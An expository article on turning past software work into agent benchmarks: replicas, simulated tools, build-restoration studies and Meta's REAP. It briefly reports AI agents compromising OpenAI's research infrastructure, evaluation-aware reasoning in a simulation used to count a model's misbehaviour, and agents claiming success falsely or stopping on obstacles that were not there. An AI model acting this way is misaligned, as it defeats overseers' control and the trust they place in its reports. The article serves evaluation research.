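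Setting up a service can be difficult for an agent, as *ABC-Bench* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) shows. The benchmark has 224 tasks on open-source web services. The agent works in one container, and the benchmark then builds and starts the service in another and sends it real web requests. In 92 of the tasks, the agent also has to write the files that set the service up. For these, Yang and colleagues measure separately whether the service starts and whether it then works. With GPT-5, the service started less than half the time, but once running it passed more than 80% of the functional tests. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, it started about 78% of the time and then passed about 80% of the tests.

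Both models date from 2025, so current agents should do better. But each service in *ABC-Bench* fits in a container, while an internal service may not start until several others are running. The tester should normally get the replica running before the agent begins, unless setting it up was part of the engineer's job.

A replica also keeps its state between attempts, so one agent may find files that another left behind. Writes can also be delayed, so a grader that checks a database the moment the agent stops may miss a change that arrives slightly later. *When Is an Agent Evaluation Over?* (2026) separates these effects from the agent's own choices by replaying a fixed list of tool calls. Its tests vary the delay before a write takes effect, up to 250 milliseconds, and whether successive runs share a service, get separate ones or start from a reset.

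A small replica often can't reproduce a fault that appears only across many machines. In many large training runs, every machine must finish a step before any can start the next. Suppose each machine has a 1% chance of being slow on a given step, independently of the others. With two machines, about 2% of steps are slow (1 − 0.99^2). With 300 machines, about 95% are slow (1 − 0.99^300). An agent using the two-machine replica would see only occasional slow steps, even though the engineers were dealing with a run that was slow almost all the time.

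The tester can deliberately slow one machine to make the fault visible. But the tester must already know the cause to do this, and the artificial delay may be easier to find than the original. Some faults also depend on equipment that a small replica doesn't have, such as a network switch that drops data only under heavy traffic.

### Restricted access to the live service

Sometimes the simplest choice is to let the agent use the real service under limits. The tester can issue a read-only account, set a spending cap, or put a filter in front of the service that passes only approved requests. This takes little work to set up, and the agent gets real responses.

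However, the responses reflect the current state of the services. Code search now finds the reference change, and the dashboard may no longer have the charts from the week of the slowdown. A date filter helps only if the service kept its old data. Read-only access can also expose private information, and it prevents the agent from submitting a job, as the researcher did to test the fix.

An agent can appear to fail a task because the test environment lacks access to something the task needs. InstaLILY's *Every merged PR is a benchmark* describes tests that the company built from its own past code changes. All 20 tasks from one codebase stopped with errors because the machine running the tests couldn't read a private package server. InstaLILY left these runs out of its averages instead of counting them as agent failures.

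A company can also change the access rules. On 20 July 2026, OpenAI temporarily shut down the container service it used for training after discovering that AI agents had compromised its research infrastructure. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), it then restored the service "with significant additional restrictions". Computing power used for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scored attempts at tasks, fell sharply while teams adapted their workflows.

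This affects any task that used the service before that date. Suppose an engineer fixed a training job in June and its launch script downloaded a file from another internal system. If the new rules block that download, the same script now fails, even with the base commit and container image intact. The agent would have to solve an access problem that the engineer never had.

Access rules can also depend on which model is being tested. From 7 August, OpenAI required its Astra model to run in higher-security research environments. A tester comparing Astra with an older model on the same cluster task would need to run both in the stricter environment. Otherwise, a difference in scores might come from the access rules.

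Anthropic has also tightened access. It reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) that it had suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

### Simulation by a language model

A language model can also simulate the service. It receives the agent's request, the earlier requests and perhaps some documentation, and writes a plausible response. This approach needs almost no engineering for each new service and can handle any request, but every call costs money, and the responses may include invented facts or contradict earlier ones.

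*GroupTravelBench* (2026) uses a model only to fill gaps in its recordings. When a request isn't in the recordings, the system gives the model the eight most similar recorded requests as examples. It saves the invented response in a separate file, so the recordings stay accurate and researchers can later replace the invented response with a real one.

Most tests of such simulators measure whether the output is plausible or useful, which is a weaker standard than accuracy. In *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), graders compare a simulated tool's output with the real output, but they check session-specific details only for valid format and reasonable content, because the simulator has no access to the real environment. An invented figure for how long the GPUs waited could therefore pass, even though the whole diagnosis depends on it.

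*Gecko* (2026) tests the usefulness of simulated tool responses more directly. Agents attempted tasks from a public benchmark of tool use, and a language model judged from each transcript whether the agent had completed its task. The model correctly identified 96.7% of the successes when the tools were real and 91.3% when they were simulated, and 87.5% of the failures in both cases. The simulated responses therefore usually supported the right verdict on these tasks.

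Long tasks are likely to be harder to simulate. *EnvSimBench* (2026) cites earlier work in which a model predicted a program's behavior less accurately as linked state changes accumulated. A debugging session on a cluster involves many such changes, because each edit and job affects what the next command should return.

### OpenAI's simulation of 54,218 coding tasks

OpenAI has tested this method on its own employees' work with Codex, its coding agent. Williams and colleagues used about 120,000 records of such work, all from cases where OpenAI still had the full state of the code. They gave the model that simulated the tools four kinds of help:

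- the original conversation, so that an identical call could get the identical response
- the code at the right commit, with files that nobody had committed, in a container where the simulator could run commands
- a searchable database of past tool calls and their responses
- read-only access to network services

To measure realism, the researchers showed another model a real and a simulated continuation of the same conversation and asked it to pick the real one. Without the added help, the judge chose the simulated version 11.6% of the time. With all four kinds of help, it did so 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. The restored code and recorded responses therefore account for some of the realism, and the result is little evidence of how well a language model would simulate services unaided.

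OpenAI ran a simulation of its GPT-6 Astra model on 54,218 past Codex tasks. It used only tasks that included at least one tool call and whose conversation and workspace it could recover. For each task, it kept the earlier conversation fixed and had GPT-6 Astra produce the final turn. A language model wrote the responses to the tool calls and could run code in a reconstructed workspace to inform them. The responses were therefore partly real and partly invented, and OpenAI does not give the proportions.

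The simulation matched real use well but imperfectly. A judge mistook the simulated version for the real one in 42.6% of comparisons. Astra's written reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of the simulated tasks, compared with 0.76% in the original work. But several models had produced the original work, so part of that gap may come from differences between the models rather than from the simulation. OpenAI therefore considers the 42.6% figure more informative. It also found that models reasoned about grading or monitoring almost equally often in the simulation and in real use.

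The purpose was to predict how often Astra would misbehave. Astra had 34 tasks with serious flags, compared with 73 for the previous model. These counts can be useful even if some responses are wrong, as long as the errors affect both models similarly. Williams and colleagues found some support for this approach when they simulated a model on its own past Codex work and got rates of misbehaviour similar to the real ones.

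Rerunning one engineering task is more demanding, because a single wrong response can hide the cause of a bug. Even if a judge fails to spot the simulated version, the real scheduler might have returned different output. If the original conversation contains the researcher's diagnosis, the simulator may also leak it by producing clues that point to the index file. Since OpenAI chose tasks with a recoverable workspace, the results may not apply to work that depended mainly on a cluster.

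The agent may also notice the simulation. In a separate test of Astra, the UK's AI Security Institute used other language models to simulate every tool call. OpenAI reports that Astra often considered whether its environment was simulated and sometimes correctly identified inaccuracies in it. The institute has not yet established how much this affected Astra's actions. In a debugging task, an agent could mistake such an inaccuracy for the bug.

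## Large rebuilding studies: how many old revisions still run

The survival model for a task's external parts gives only hypothetical odds, so Nourry and Higo's study is useful as a count of real failures. They tried to rebuild 14,159 old revisions of open-source programs and reported in October 2026 that 9,868 (69.7%) no longer completed reconstruction and verification.

All the cases come from OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that runs open-source programs on huge numbers of generated inputs to find crashes. When a program crashes, the service files a report with the input that caused the crash. Each report shows that the program built and ran at the time, so a failure now can't be because the code never worked.

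The researchers used an extended version of ARVO, an existing tool for reconstructing OSS-Fuzz cases. ARVO already picks dependency revisions from the right period, adjusts base images and works around some missing downloads, so the 69.7% failed despite a first round of automatic repair. The figure includes some failures caused by the researchers' own machines, and they deliberately oversampled languages other than C and C++, so the failure rate for OSS-Fuzz as a whole could be higher or lower.

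### Whether the old crash still happens

After a rebuild, the researchers run the recorded input on both the faulty revision, which should crash, and the fixed revision, which should not. A check like this would catch the slow loader's problem with today's storage package.

Nourry and Higo attempted to repair 2,451 of the failed cases. Their main results count builds that complete, and they report the crash check separately:

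| Result | Cases | Share of attempted cases |
|---|---|---|
| The program built again | 755 | 30.8% |
| It also crashed on the recorded input | 392 | 16.0% |
| The fixed revision also ran without crashing | 332 | 13.5% |

Nearly half of the successful builds did not reproduce the crash. In some of these cases, restoration may not have failed, because ARVO's developers had found inputs that did not crash even an archived copy of the original faulty program. The repairs don't seem to be the cause either, since the crash reappeared in 52.7% of the builds that succeeded with a repair and 50.7% of those that succeeded without one.

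Of the 755 builds, 286 succeeded on a later attempt without any repair. The researchers could not determine why, though a temporary outage at a download site could explain it. To check whether the other 469 had needed their repairs, they ran cases once with the saved repair and once without. In the 49 usable comparisons, 24 cases needed the repair and 25 built either way. The total of 469 therefore overstates what the repairs achieved, and it makes sense to retry a failed build before trying to fix it.

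### Shared causes and the age of a build

The study sorted similar failures into 1,106 groups, and the ten largest contained 30.6% of the cases with detailed logs. One rule, which redirects downloads of archives used by the mapping library GDAL, helped restore 67 builds. But 727 failures were unlike any other, and each may need its own diagnosis.

Nourry and Higo found no clear evidence that older builds are harder to repair, though the survival model, in which tasks lose parts every year, might suggest that they are. They split the cases from each of 23 projects into an older and a newer half. The older half had more unrepaired cases in five projects, fewer in ten, and the same number in the other eight. Chance could easily produce a difference of this size (p = 0.302).

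This doesn't refute the model, because every case in the comparison had already failed at least once. The test measured how hard broken builds are to repair, not how soon builds break. It was also fairly small, with 884 cases. Shared causes could explain the result. For example, when a publisher retires a base image, every revision that uses it breaks on the same day, whatever its age.

Repair success depended much more on the project than on the age of the case. All but 3.0% of the attempted cases from HarfBuzz, a text-layout library, were repaired, but none of those from four other projects were. A company estimating how many of its old tasks it can restore would probably learn more from trying a few in each project than from looking at their dates.

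### How the repair loop works

Nourry and Higo's system, Relay, tries to diagnose each recurring failure once and reuse the repair:

1. Relay builds a case and saves the log.
2. It removes details such as file paths and version numbers from the error message, and groups the case with similar failures.
3. If a stored rule matches the failure, Relay applies it and rebuilds.
4. If no rule matches, a language model studies a few cases from the group and proposes a rule, which consists of a condition and a change to the build files.
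5. Relay tests the rule on those cases. It keeps the rule if a build succeeds or fails with a different error.
6. Relay continues from the new error. It stops when the build succeeds, when no rule applies or when two attempts in a row end in the same failure.
7. An agent can then work on the unrepaired case individually.

A good rule has to be general. In one group of failures, the build needed a version of the Rust compiler that was missing from the machine. Relay's rule installs whichever version the error message names, and it restored 22 cases in seven projects. A rule that always installed the same version would have helped only one project.

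Relay applied 408 rules, and 52 of them contributed to the 469 builds. In the first three months, one of the researchers chose which failures to work on and revised the model's proposals, and the rules contributed to 231 restored builds. Relay then ran without human help for two weeks and added 238. The second phase was about six times as fast, but the difference can't be credited to automation alone, because the second phase started with the rules from the first, and the first included developing the system.

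In the automated phase, the rules helped restore 28.8% of the attempted C cases but only 2.3% of the Rust cases. They helped restore only two of the 49 attempted cases in Python, the language of most public agent benchmarks.

The researchers also tested the finished rules on 400 cases they had set aside, and the rules restored none of them. In 376 cases, no rule matched the error. The 400 cases were probably harder than average, because they came from what was left after Relay had worked through many of the most promising groups. Still, a collection of rules seems of little use for kinds of failure nobody has studied yet.

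### Rules and agents on the same failures

An agent can investigate a failure that no rule covers, but it has to start from scratch on every build. Nourry and Higo compared agents with rules on 50 cases that rules had restored before and that still failed without a repair. The agents used Qwen3.8-27B, a small model with public weights, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra.

| Method | Builds restored, out of 50 | Build attempts per restored case |
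|---|---|---|
| Rules | 30 | 1.57 |
| Agent with Qwen3.8 | 26 | 5.58 |
| Agent with Terra | 24 | 3.67 |
| Rules, then Qwen3.8 | 39 | 2.85 |
| Rules, then Terra | 37 | 2.24 |

The differences between the first three totals are small enough that they could be due to chance, but the methods often succeeded on different cases, so using both restored more. The researchers calculated the last two rows by adding up separate runs, without having an agent continue from where the rules had stopped. Applying the rules first would have reduced the charges for Terra from $10.53 to $4.41.

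The choice of cases favoured the rules, since rules had restored all 50 before, but this time they failed on 20. The study doesn't establish why, but package servers and download sites kept changing during it. This is another reason to store a finished image as soon as it works.

The agents did worse on 57 cases that the rules had left unrepaired. Each of the three models restored between 10 and 16 of them (17.5% to 28.1%), and 20 were restored by at least one model. The agents sometimes stopped too early. In 28 cases, a model stopped after reporting a missing resource or an infrastructure fault, but another model restored three of these. A stronger model, GPT-5.6 Sol, restored four of the 12 cases it completed, the same number as the much smaller Qwen3.8. Many of its runs hit the limit on how much text it could process, so this is weak evidence about what a better model could do.

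### Build scripts from neighbouring commits

Relay looks for similar errors across many projects. Repairs can also come from versions of the same project a few weeks older or newer, since its build requirements usually change slowly. Sehgal, Hou and colleagues (2026) used this approach in *FORMULACODE* to build a benchmark of speed improvements in scientific Python packages.

These packages are harder to restore than most Python code because their fastest parts are written in compiled languages such as C or Fortran. Each environment has to compile the package from source, because with a ready-made download the benchmark would measure the published package instead of the code in the pull request.

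For each pull request, the system collects up to ten build scripts that have worked for the same repository. It tries them in order, starting with the script from the closest commit. If they all fail, a language model reads the error logs and writes a new script. The system accepts a script only if the package can be imported, its speed measurements run, and its test suite runs without errors.

Sehgal and colleagues built working containers for 1,232 of 3,181 pull requests, at a reported cost of $446, or about 36 cents per container. The 39% success rate is a minimum, because they stopped early for lack of resources and expect more of the remaining pull requests to build.

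The researchers then checked whether the original engineer's change still made the code faster. They measured the old and new code repeatedly on the same type of cloud machine and kept a task only if at least one measurement showed a clear improvement. This left 957 tasks, so 22% of the working containers did not yield a usable one. Some of the rejected changes may never have improved speed much, since they had deliberately included doubtful cases earlier. A speed problem can also disappear on different hardware.

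### One environment before the fix and another after it

A reference change sometimes alters the environment as well as the code. Suppose the researcher had fixed the slow loader with a new caching library and added it to the project's list of dependencies. A container built from the base commit would lack that library, so the researcher's own fix would fail there, and a tester might wrongly discard the task.

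*MemDev-Bench* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by preparing two environments for each task. The benchmark tests whether agents benefit from remembering earlier work on a project, so it needs many old tasks from the same repositories. It has 4,869 tasks from 22 repositories in four programming languages.

The system starts with a shared image for the base commit, c. It then applies the test changes, T, and the solution, S, to make two versions of the code:

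before the fix = c + T

after the fix = c + S + T

For each version, the system works out again which packages, build tools and settings the code needs. It first applies fixed rules to the project's configuration files. If something is still missing, it looks for a setup that worked on an earlier task under matching conditions, and retests that setup before using it. It calls an agent only if both methods fail, and saves the agent's successful setup for later tasks.

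The system then freezes both environments and tests whether it can restore them. It starts a new container without internet access, restores the frozen files and runs the tests. It does this three times for each version, without reinstalling anything between runs. A test counts as fail-to-pass only if it fails all three times before the fix and passes all three times after it. These runs are good evidence that the stored copy is complete, because a container that still needed a package from the internet would fail. They can't show that the frozen packages are the ones the original engineer had.

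Many systems separate the tests from the solution by treating every file in a test folder as part of the tests. Chen and colleagues point out that ordinary code may use a helper function from that folder. If the engineer's task was to repair that function, these systems would put the repair into the "before" version, and the agent would start with part of the solution. Chen and colleagues' system instead examines how the files use one another.

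The tester still has to decide which environment to give the agent. In the caching example, the "before" environment lacks a library that the agent may reasonably want to install, but the "after" environment includes it, which gives the agent a hint.

### Browser engines and Linux kernels

Most of these projects fit easily into a container. In *SEC-bench Pro*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) restored the Linux kernel and the JavaScript engines in Chrome and Firefox, which are much larger, with millions of lines of code each. The benchmark tests whether agents can find known security flaws, and OpenAI has used it to evaluate its newest models.

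Coding agents did the restoration work. Each agent received the original bug report, a small program that triggers the flaw, and a description of the expected error. It built the old revision, ran the program, and kept adjusting the build until the crash matched the report. For the Linux tasks, the old kernel booted inside a virtual machine.

An agent might claim success without achieving it, so Lee and colleagues check every result automatically. The triggering program must cause the expected type of crash in at least one of several runs on the faulty version, and every run on the fixed version must end without a relevant crash. The second check is stricter because some flaws depend on timing and appear only occasionally.

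The benchmark contains 344 tasks that passed both checks, including 137 from the Linux kernel. It shows that agents can restore old versions of very large programs when a report gives an exact symptom to reproduce. It doesn't provide a survival rate to compare with the 69.7% failure rate from OSS-Fuzz. For example, the researchers started with 450 security reports for Chrome's engine and ended with 103 tasks, but before any rebuilding they removed reports that lacked a triggering program or a linked fix, or that concerned another part of the browser.

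### From 12 repositories to thousands

Automated restoration is fairly new. People set up the environments for the original SWE-bench by hand, which limited it to 12 repositories. According to *Automated Benchmark Generation for Repository-Level Coding Tasks*, this may have made the results unrepresentative. The paper describes SetupAgent, which automatically installs dependencies from the right period. It produced an extended version of SWE-bench with hundreds of repositories and a second benchmark of applications. Agents' success rates on the new tasks were up to 40% lower. The environments probably don't explain the whole gap, because the new tasks also had vaguer descriptions and more complex fixes. Still, the gap suggests that a company could overestimate an agent by testing it only on the projects that are easiest to restore.

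In *SWE-rebench*, Badertdinov, Golubev and colleagues (2025) automated the work on a larger scale. They started with about 450,000 pull requests from more than 30,000 repositories and selected 153,400 that had tests and a clear link to a reported issue. A language model read each project's installation files and wrote up to three setup recipes, which it could revise after an error. This produced 21,336 tasks from 3,468 repositories.

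The system found a working recipe for at least one task in 31% of the repositories. This measures the setup method better than the final number of tasks, which also excludes pull requests whose tests did not distinguish the old code from the fixed code. But failing to find a working recipe doesn't prove that the old code can no longer run, since a better agent or a patient engineer might have succeeded.

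To save effort, Badertdinov and colleagues usually prepare one environment for all tasks from the same minor version of a project. They base it on the latest of those tasks because later commits often fix the setup. An earlier task may therefore run with libraries its engineer did not have. Once setup succeeds, the system records the exact version of every package to prevent later changes.

Recorded versions don't guarantee that an environment will work elsewhere. In *daVinci-Env*, Fu, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran the SWE-rebench environments on their own machines and kept about 18,800 of the 21,300. In the rest, the reference change did not run successfully. They don't say how many of these failures came from decay and how many from differences between machines.

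Their own collection is larger, with 45,320 environments from about 12,800 Python repositories. One agent writes the container recipe, and another writes a script to run the tests, adding new tests where necessary. The script must fail on the old code and pass on the fixed code. A third agent reads the logs even when the script passes, because a script can report success without running any tests. The work took about two weeks on 64 machines.

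Building the collection cost about $891,000, or $19.66 per environment. That is more than 50 times the 36 cents in *FORMULACODE*, but the comparison means little because the two figures cover different work. Sehgal and colleagues' figure covers producing build scripts for 75 repositories, where one script could often serve several tasks. Fu and colleagues' figure covers constructing environments for thousands of repositories, with a system that also had to write and check the test scripts. It also includes many failed attempts, since they processed about 572,000 pull requests to get their 45,320 environments.

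### Automated builders in 2026

Newer systems concentrate on the setup itself. *Graph-Guided Repository Environment Construction* (Pan, Zhang and Zhang, 2026) describes a system that maps everything a project needs, including packages, system libraries, services and settings, and records which of these the agent has installed. The system was tested on 200 Python repositories, most of which another agent had failed to set up in ten steps. It set up 81.0% of the 200 well enough to load the tests, compared with 71.5% for Claude Code, Anthropic's general coding agent, which used the same language model and about a third more text.

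Tests load much more often than they pass. On average, only 59.3% of a repository's known tests passed in the new system's environments, and 50.3% in Claude Code's, so checking only whether tests load would overestimate both systems. As in *HerAgent*, the new system repeats its setup in a clean container before accepting it. Only one of its recipes then failed to build, compared with 22 of Claude Code's.

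*EnvAgent* (Cheng, Low and colleagues, 2026) compared its builder with two general agents, Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, on 54 repositories in several languages, including 21 from published research. Averaged over four language models, the builder produced 43.5 containers that built and started, against 23.5 for the general agents. This is partly because the general agents typically stopped after about a minute, while the builder often worked for half an hour. All four models were old or inexpensive, so the results don't show what the best agents can do now.

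Model costs can be compared fairly in this study because both sides used the same models and repositories. With GPT-4.1, the new builder cost about $3.00 per working container, including failed attempts, and Codex cost about $1.90. With Claude Opus 4, the new builder cost about $11.60 and Claude Code about $1.25. A company could save money by trying the cheaper method first and using the expensive one only on failures, much as Relay applies rules before agents.

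Cheng and colleagues warn that a container that builds and starts may still be wrong. For example, a test suite may skip tests that need a missing optional package and still report success. To catch such problems, they wrote 2,108 checks for the 54 repositories. The checks cover installed versions, settings and whether important commands run.

Experience from one project can also help with another. *EnvPilot* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gave an agent 667 short lessons from earlier setup attempts, each with a problem, its cause and a command that had fixed it. The agent succeeded on 75% of 112 tasks in nine programming languages. This is the same idea as Relay's rules, except that the agent decides whether a lesson applies.

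### Private services and the difficulty of restored tasks

All these studies use public projects, which mostly run without a company's internal services. Even so, missing services can make their tests fail. Pan and colleagues looked at the tests that still failed in environments their system had successfully built. Of these, 55.6% failed with a type of error that mostly means a required service, such as a database, was not running. Another 21.9% failed with an error that usually indicates a missing setting.

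An agent can normally install and start a public database in the container, but it can't do the same with a private job scheduler or an internal storage package that the company has deleted. Restoration rates for internal tasks could therefore be much lower than those for public code. But a company can keep copies of its own packages and ask the people who wrote them, which outside researchers usually can't. None of these studies measures the net effect of these differences, or tries to restore a large training run on a GPU cluster.

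The studies also give little evidence of whether a restored task is as hard as it was for the original engineer. After building their 45,320 environments, Fu and colleagues spent another $576,000 having a model attempt the tasks and selecting the useful ones, which left about 9,000 environments of suitable difficulty for training. Many of the others had passed every technical check but were impossible to solve or too easy for the model, for instance because the issue already named the file and the text to change.

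An agent's access to information can change a task's difficulty even when the code, packages and tests stay the same. *MemDev-Bench* gave an agent 344 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. With unrestricted web access, the agent solved 93.3% of them and often found the original fix online. It solved 73.2% when search engines and code-hosting sites were blocked and it was prohibited from reading the repository's history. Checking the build or running the fail-to-pass tests on the reference change would not reveal this difference, because neither involves the agent.

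## A company report: Meta's monorepo

Meta's engineers rely on the kind of internal services that public projects mostly lack. Jha and colleagues built REAP, a system that turns finished work in Meta's monorepo into test tasks. They decided against restoring the old environments because of what they call the "time travel" problem. A tester can go back to an old commit but can't restore the earlier versions of many of the tools that engineers use on the code.

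| Part of the environment | How long it lasts | Problem on an old commit |
|---|---|---|
| Code search and file navigation | Follows the latest code, with a limited view of the past | Results don't match the files in front of the agent |
| Command-line tools and compilers | Typically 30 to 365 days | The old versions have expired |
| Precomputed indexes of the repository | Days to weeks | Builds and code checks lack data they depend on |
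| Test logs and records of failures | A short time | The agent can't see the errors that the engineer saw |

The indexes map the whole repository so the build system doesn't have to scan everything again. A tester could try to make a new index for an old commit, but today's tools may be incompatible with the old code.

Company policy can block a rerun even when nothing is missing. Meta's rules may forbid running outdated code against services close to production (the systems that real users depend on). If the slow loader were Meta's, a tester might have the old storage package but not permission to connect it to the storage servers.

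An earlier Meta benchmark, described in *Agentic Program Repair from Test Failures at Scale* (Maddila, Tait and colleagues, 2025), dealt with these limits by using only recent work. Its 123 test failures all came from the 90 days before the team collected them. Before every evaluation, the team rechecked that the tests failed without the human engineer's fix and passed with it.

### From a developer's request to a fail-to-pass test

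REAP starts from conversations between Meta's developers and an AI coding assistant. The task description is exactly what the developer typed, and the reference change is the code merged as a result. The assistant logs which of its suggestions end up in merged code, and these logs link each conversation to a change. Jha and colleagues left out changes that came from several conversations, and for this study kept only conversations with a single developer request.

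The system then works through five steps:

1. It filters the requests. A language model sorts each one into one of 17 types and keeps those that tests can judge, such as bug fixes. It drops others, such as requests to explain code.
2. It backs out the reference change from today's code and leaves everything else alone.
3. It retrieves candidate tests. A service in the build system lists the tests that the changed files probably affect, and REAP keeps those that passed when they last ran on the current code.
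4. It filters the tests for relevance. A second model reads the change and the source of each test, and looks for a real dependency between them. A similar name is not enough.
5. It runs each remaining test three times on the backed-out code and counts only the third run. If that run fails, the test becomes a fail-to-pass test, unless the log shows a known infrastructure error.

The first two runs are a warm-up. Meta spreads its tests over many machines, and the system has to prepare a sandbox for each test. Early runs often fail because the sandbox isn't ready. Such a failure looks like a fail-to-pass result, since the test passed on the current code and fails on the backed-out code. But the test will pass later even if the agent changes nothing, so counting it inflates the agent's score.

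Suppose 1,000 candidate tests are unrelated to a change, and sandbox problems make 20% of them fail on the first run but only 1% on the third. Using the third run's results instead of the first's would reduce the number of tests wrongly admitted from 200 to 10.

Requiring a failure in all three runs would be safer still. A true fail-to-pass test should fail every time, so the stricter rule would lose few good tests, and it would reject most of those 10. *MemDev-Bench* uses a similar rule. REAP also relies on the tests' last recorded pass at this stage instead of rerunning them with the reference change in place. If a test has broken since then, it fails with or without the fix, and every agent will appear to have failed the task.

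The order of the steps affects how many tasks result. Jha and colleagues first ran every candidate test once and checked relevance afterwards, which produced 108 tasks. Checking relevance first left few enough tests to run each one three times and produced 132 tasks, including work in three languages that the first method had missed. But the new order kept only about 60% of the tasks about removing unused code, which rarely have a test that goes from failing to passing.

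The filters make some mistakes. Two of the researchers labelled samples by hand and agreed with the model on 87 of 100 requests and 43 of 50 tests. But before discussing their answers, they had agreed with each other on only 70% of the tests, so relevance is partly a matter of judgment.

### Leaks and missing edits

Backing out removes the reference change from the files, but agents can still look up past changes with internal tools, which Jha and colleagues could not block without breaking normal work. A request might say "address the CI failure on diff D123", where CI is the automated testing of proposed changes. If D123 is the reference change, an agent can look it up and find the finished fix. REAP therefore drops every conversation in which the request refers to the reference change.

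An agent might still find the change without its number. For example, the slow loader's file history would probably list the commit that added the twelve lines. The researchers also warn that any tool that displays local edits might show the edit that backed out the solution. The agent would only have to reverse that edit to recover the solution.

A task can also lack edits that the developer had made but not committed. Harvest, the benchmark that REAP produced, does not yet restore these edits, though people often ask an assistant for help with half-finished work. If the researcher with the slow loader had asked "why is the second timing message so late?", an agent without the timing messages would not know what the question referred to.

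Jha and colleagues plan to restore such edits from recorded snapshots of the developer's workspace. This may be harder with backed-out code than with an old commit, because the developer edited the code as it was that day, and today's version of the same file may have changed too much for the edits to apply.

### Tens of thousands of changes and 132 tasks

REAP filtered tens of thousands of merged changes down to 132 tasks. Every step removed some changes, for example because the request was for documentation or because no test reliably failed without the change.

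REAP also leaves out changes that it can no longer undo cleanly. For example, if a colleague had rewritten the slow loader's index code a month after the fix, the twelve lines would no longer exist in their original form and couldn't simply be removed. Microsoft's *Change2Task* has a method for recovering some of these changes.

These losses grow as the code changes. If 3% of the remaining tasks became impossible to back out each month, a set of 132 would shrink to about 92 in a year (132 × 0.97^12). Changes to frequently edited files are more likely to conflict with later work, so the surviving tasks may come disproportionately from code that few people have touched since.

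Harvest tasks are typically small, with a median reference change of 39 lines in two files and a median of one fail-to-pass test. A few reference changes are much larger, including one of 77,879 lines. The most common language is Hack, which Meta developed for its own products. Refactoring tasks (reorganising code without changing what it does) and feature requests outnumber bug fixes.

Keeping only single requests probably makes the tasks less typical of how people work with agents. *Harvesting SWE Benchmarks from Wild Vibe Coding Sessions* (Lu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) built similar tasks from whole conversations, some from a company's private records. In 87.6% of those tasks, the developer added, clarified or revised a requirement after the first message. The tasks were larger than most of Meta's, with at least 100 changed lines, so the share at Meta could be lower.

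Five models attempted each Harvest task three times, and their average solve rates ranged from 42.9% to 58.2%. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest, but GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were within about one percentage point, or little more than one of the 132 tasks. Jha and colleagues treat these three as tied and the other two, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, as clearly weaker. Newer models have replaced all five, so today's agents would probably do better.

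### Why the scores fell from 72% to 58%

In the first version of the paper, the benchmark was called ProdCodeBench and the solve rates ranged from 53.2% to 72.2%. The best score was 14 points higher than in the later version, and the worst was about 10 points higher. The two ranges come from different snapshots of the benchmark, and the tasks, filters, tools and models can all change between snapshots, so the lower scores don't mean that the agents got worse.

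Chance alone could account for a large part of such a gap. If the 132 tasks were a random sample from a much larger pool, the 95% margin of error on a score of 58.2% would be

1.96 × √(0.582 × 0.418 / 132) ≈ 0.084

or about 8 points in either direction. (Averaging three attempts makes it slightly smaller.) For the difference between two separate samples of this size, the margin is about 12 points. The same model could therefore score 58% on one snapshot and 68% on the next without any change in the model or the kind of work.

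A change in the mix of tasks can also affect some models more than others. *Benchmark Factory* (Shahidi, Poon and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI agent at Meta that builds benchmarks and revises them if they fail to separate stronger models from weaker ones. On one set of 96 tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 solved 70% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved 68%. The agent then asked for larger changes, which replaced 81 of the tasks, and the scores fell to 67% and 59%. The gap between the two models grew from 2 points to 8. The agent was deliberately moving to harder tasks, so an ordinary renewal might have a smaller effect.

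Better filters can also lower scores. When Jha and colleagues ran tests only once, infrastructure failures caused some tests to be wrongly labeled fail-to-pass, and an agent could pass these by doing nothing. If ProdCodeBench contained many such tests, part of the drop would come from correcting scores that had been too high.

### The case for renewing the tasks

Jha and colleagues argue that a monorepo benchmark has to be rolling, with its owners regularly replacing old tasks with recent ones. A fixed set of tasks would shrink as more of its changes could no longer be backed out cleanly. New tasks also match developers' current languages and tools, and they are too recent to be in a model's training data.

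The first reason is the strongest, because a task that no longer runs can't measure anything. The point about training data matters less, since private code mostly avoids that problem.

Renewal does no harm when someone is choosing between agents to use today, because all the candidates attempt the same snapshot, as in Meta's comparison of a weaker and a stronger set of tools. But it is a problem for measuring how much agents have improved since last year. Chen and colleagues, who tested their EnvPilot agent on a benchmark that ties each task to one commit, argue that results drift over time when the code version isn't pinned, which prevents fair comparisons between methods.

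Jha and colleagues answer that long-term comparison is straightforward if some tasks stay in the benchmark through each renewal. This helps, but such tasks may be few and unrepresentative. With 30 shared tasks, each one accounts for 3.3 percentage points of the score. Tasks also last only if their changes can still be reverted cleanly, which probably favours code that rarely changes.

Tasks that stay in the benchmark also change, because each run uses the current code. By a later run, the code may include new documentation, a clearer error message or a helper function that makes the fix easier. If an agent fails a task in June and solves it in December, the code may have improved rather than the agent.

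A company can partly solve this by running an older model on every new snapshot. Suppose model A solves 60% of the spring tasks. In autumn, model B solves 55% of the new tasks and model A solves 45%. Model B is 10 points better on the same tasks, even though it scored lower than model A did in spring. This method works only while the older model is still available and the harness stays the same.

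Differences between models seem to carry over to new tasks better than the scores themselves. Shahidi and colleagues tested their finished benchmarks with models they had not used to build them. GPT-5.5 solved 65.8% of the tasks and GPT-5.4 solved 60.5%, the order the researchers had predicted. When they replaced the language model that graded the work on two related benchmarks, scores rose by about 11.5 points but the ranking stayed the same. Readers can use a ranking to compare agents, but not to judge whether the best one is good enough to do an engineer's job.

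### What other companies can restore

Google has done some of what Meta could not. In *Evaluating Agent-based Program Repair at Google*, Rondon, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested an agent on 178 old bugs from the company's monorepo. Their system checks out the code from before each fix and confirms that the bug appears. While the agent works, code search returns only results from before the fix. This removes the mismatch between search results and files, as well as one source of leaks.

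The fixes in the Google study date from late June to the end of August 2024, so the oldest was about seven months old when the paper appeared in January 2025. A compiler that expires after a year would still have been available. The study shows that a company can build a search tool that limits results to what existed on a past date, but it doesn't show that Google can restore work from several years ago.

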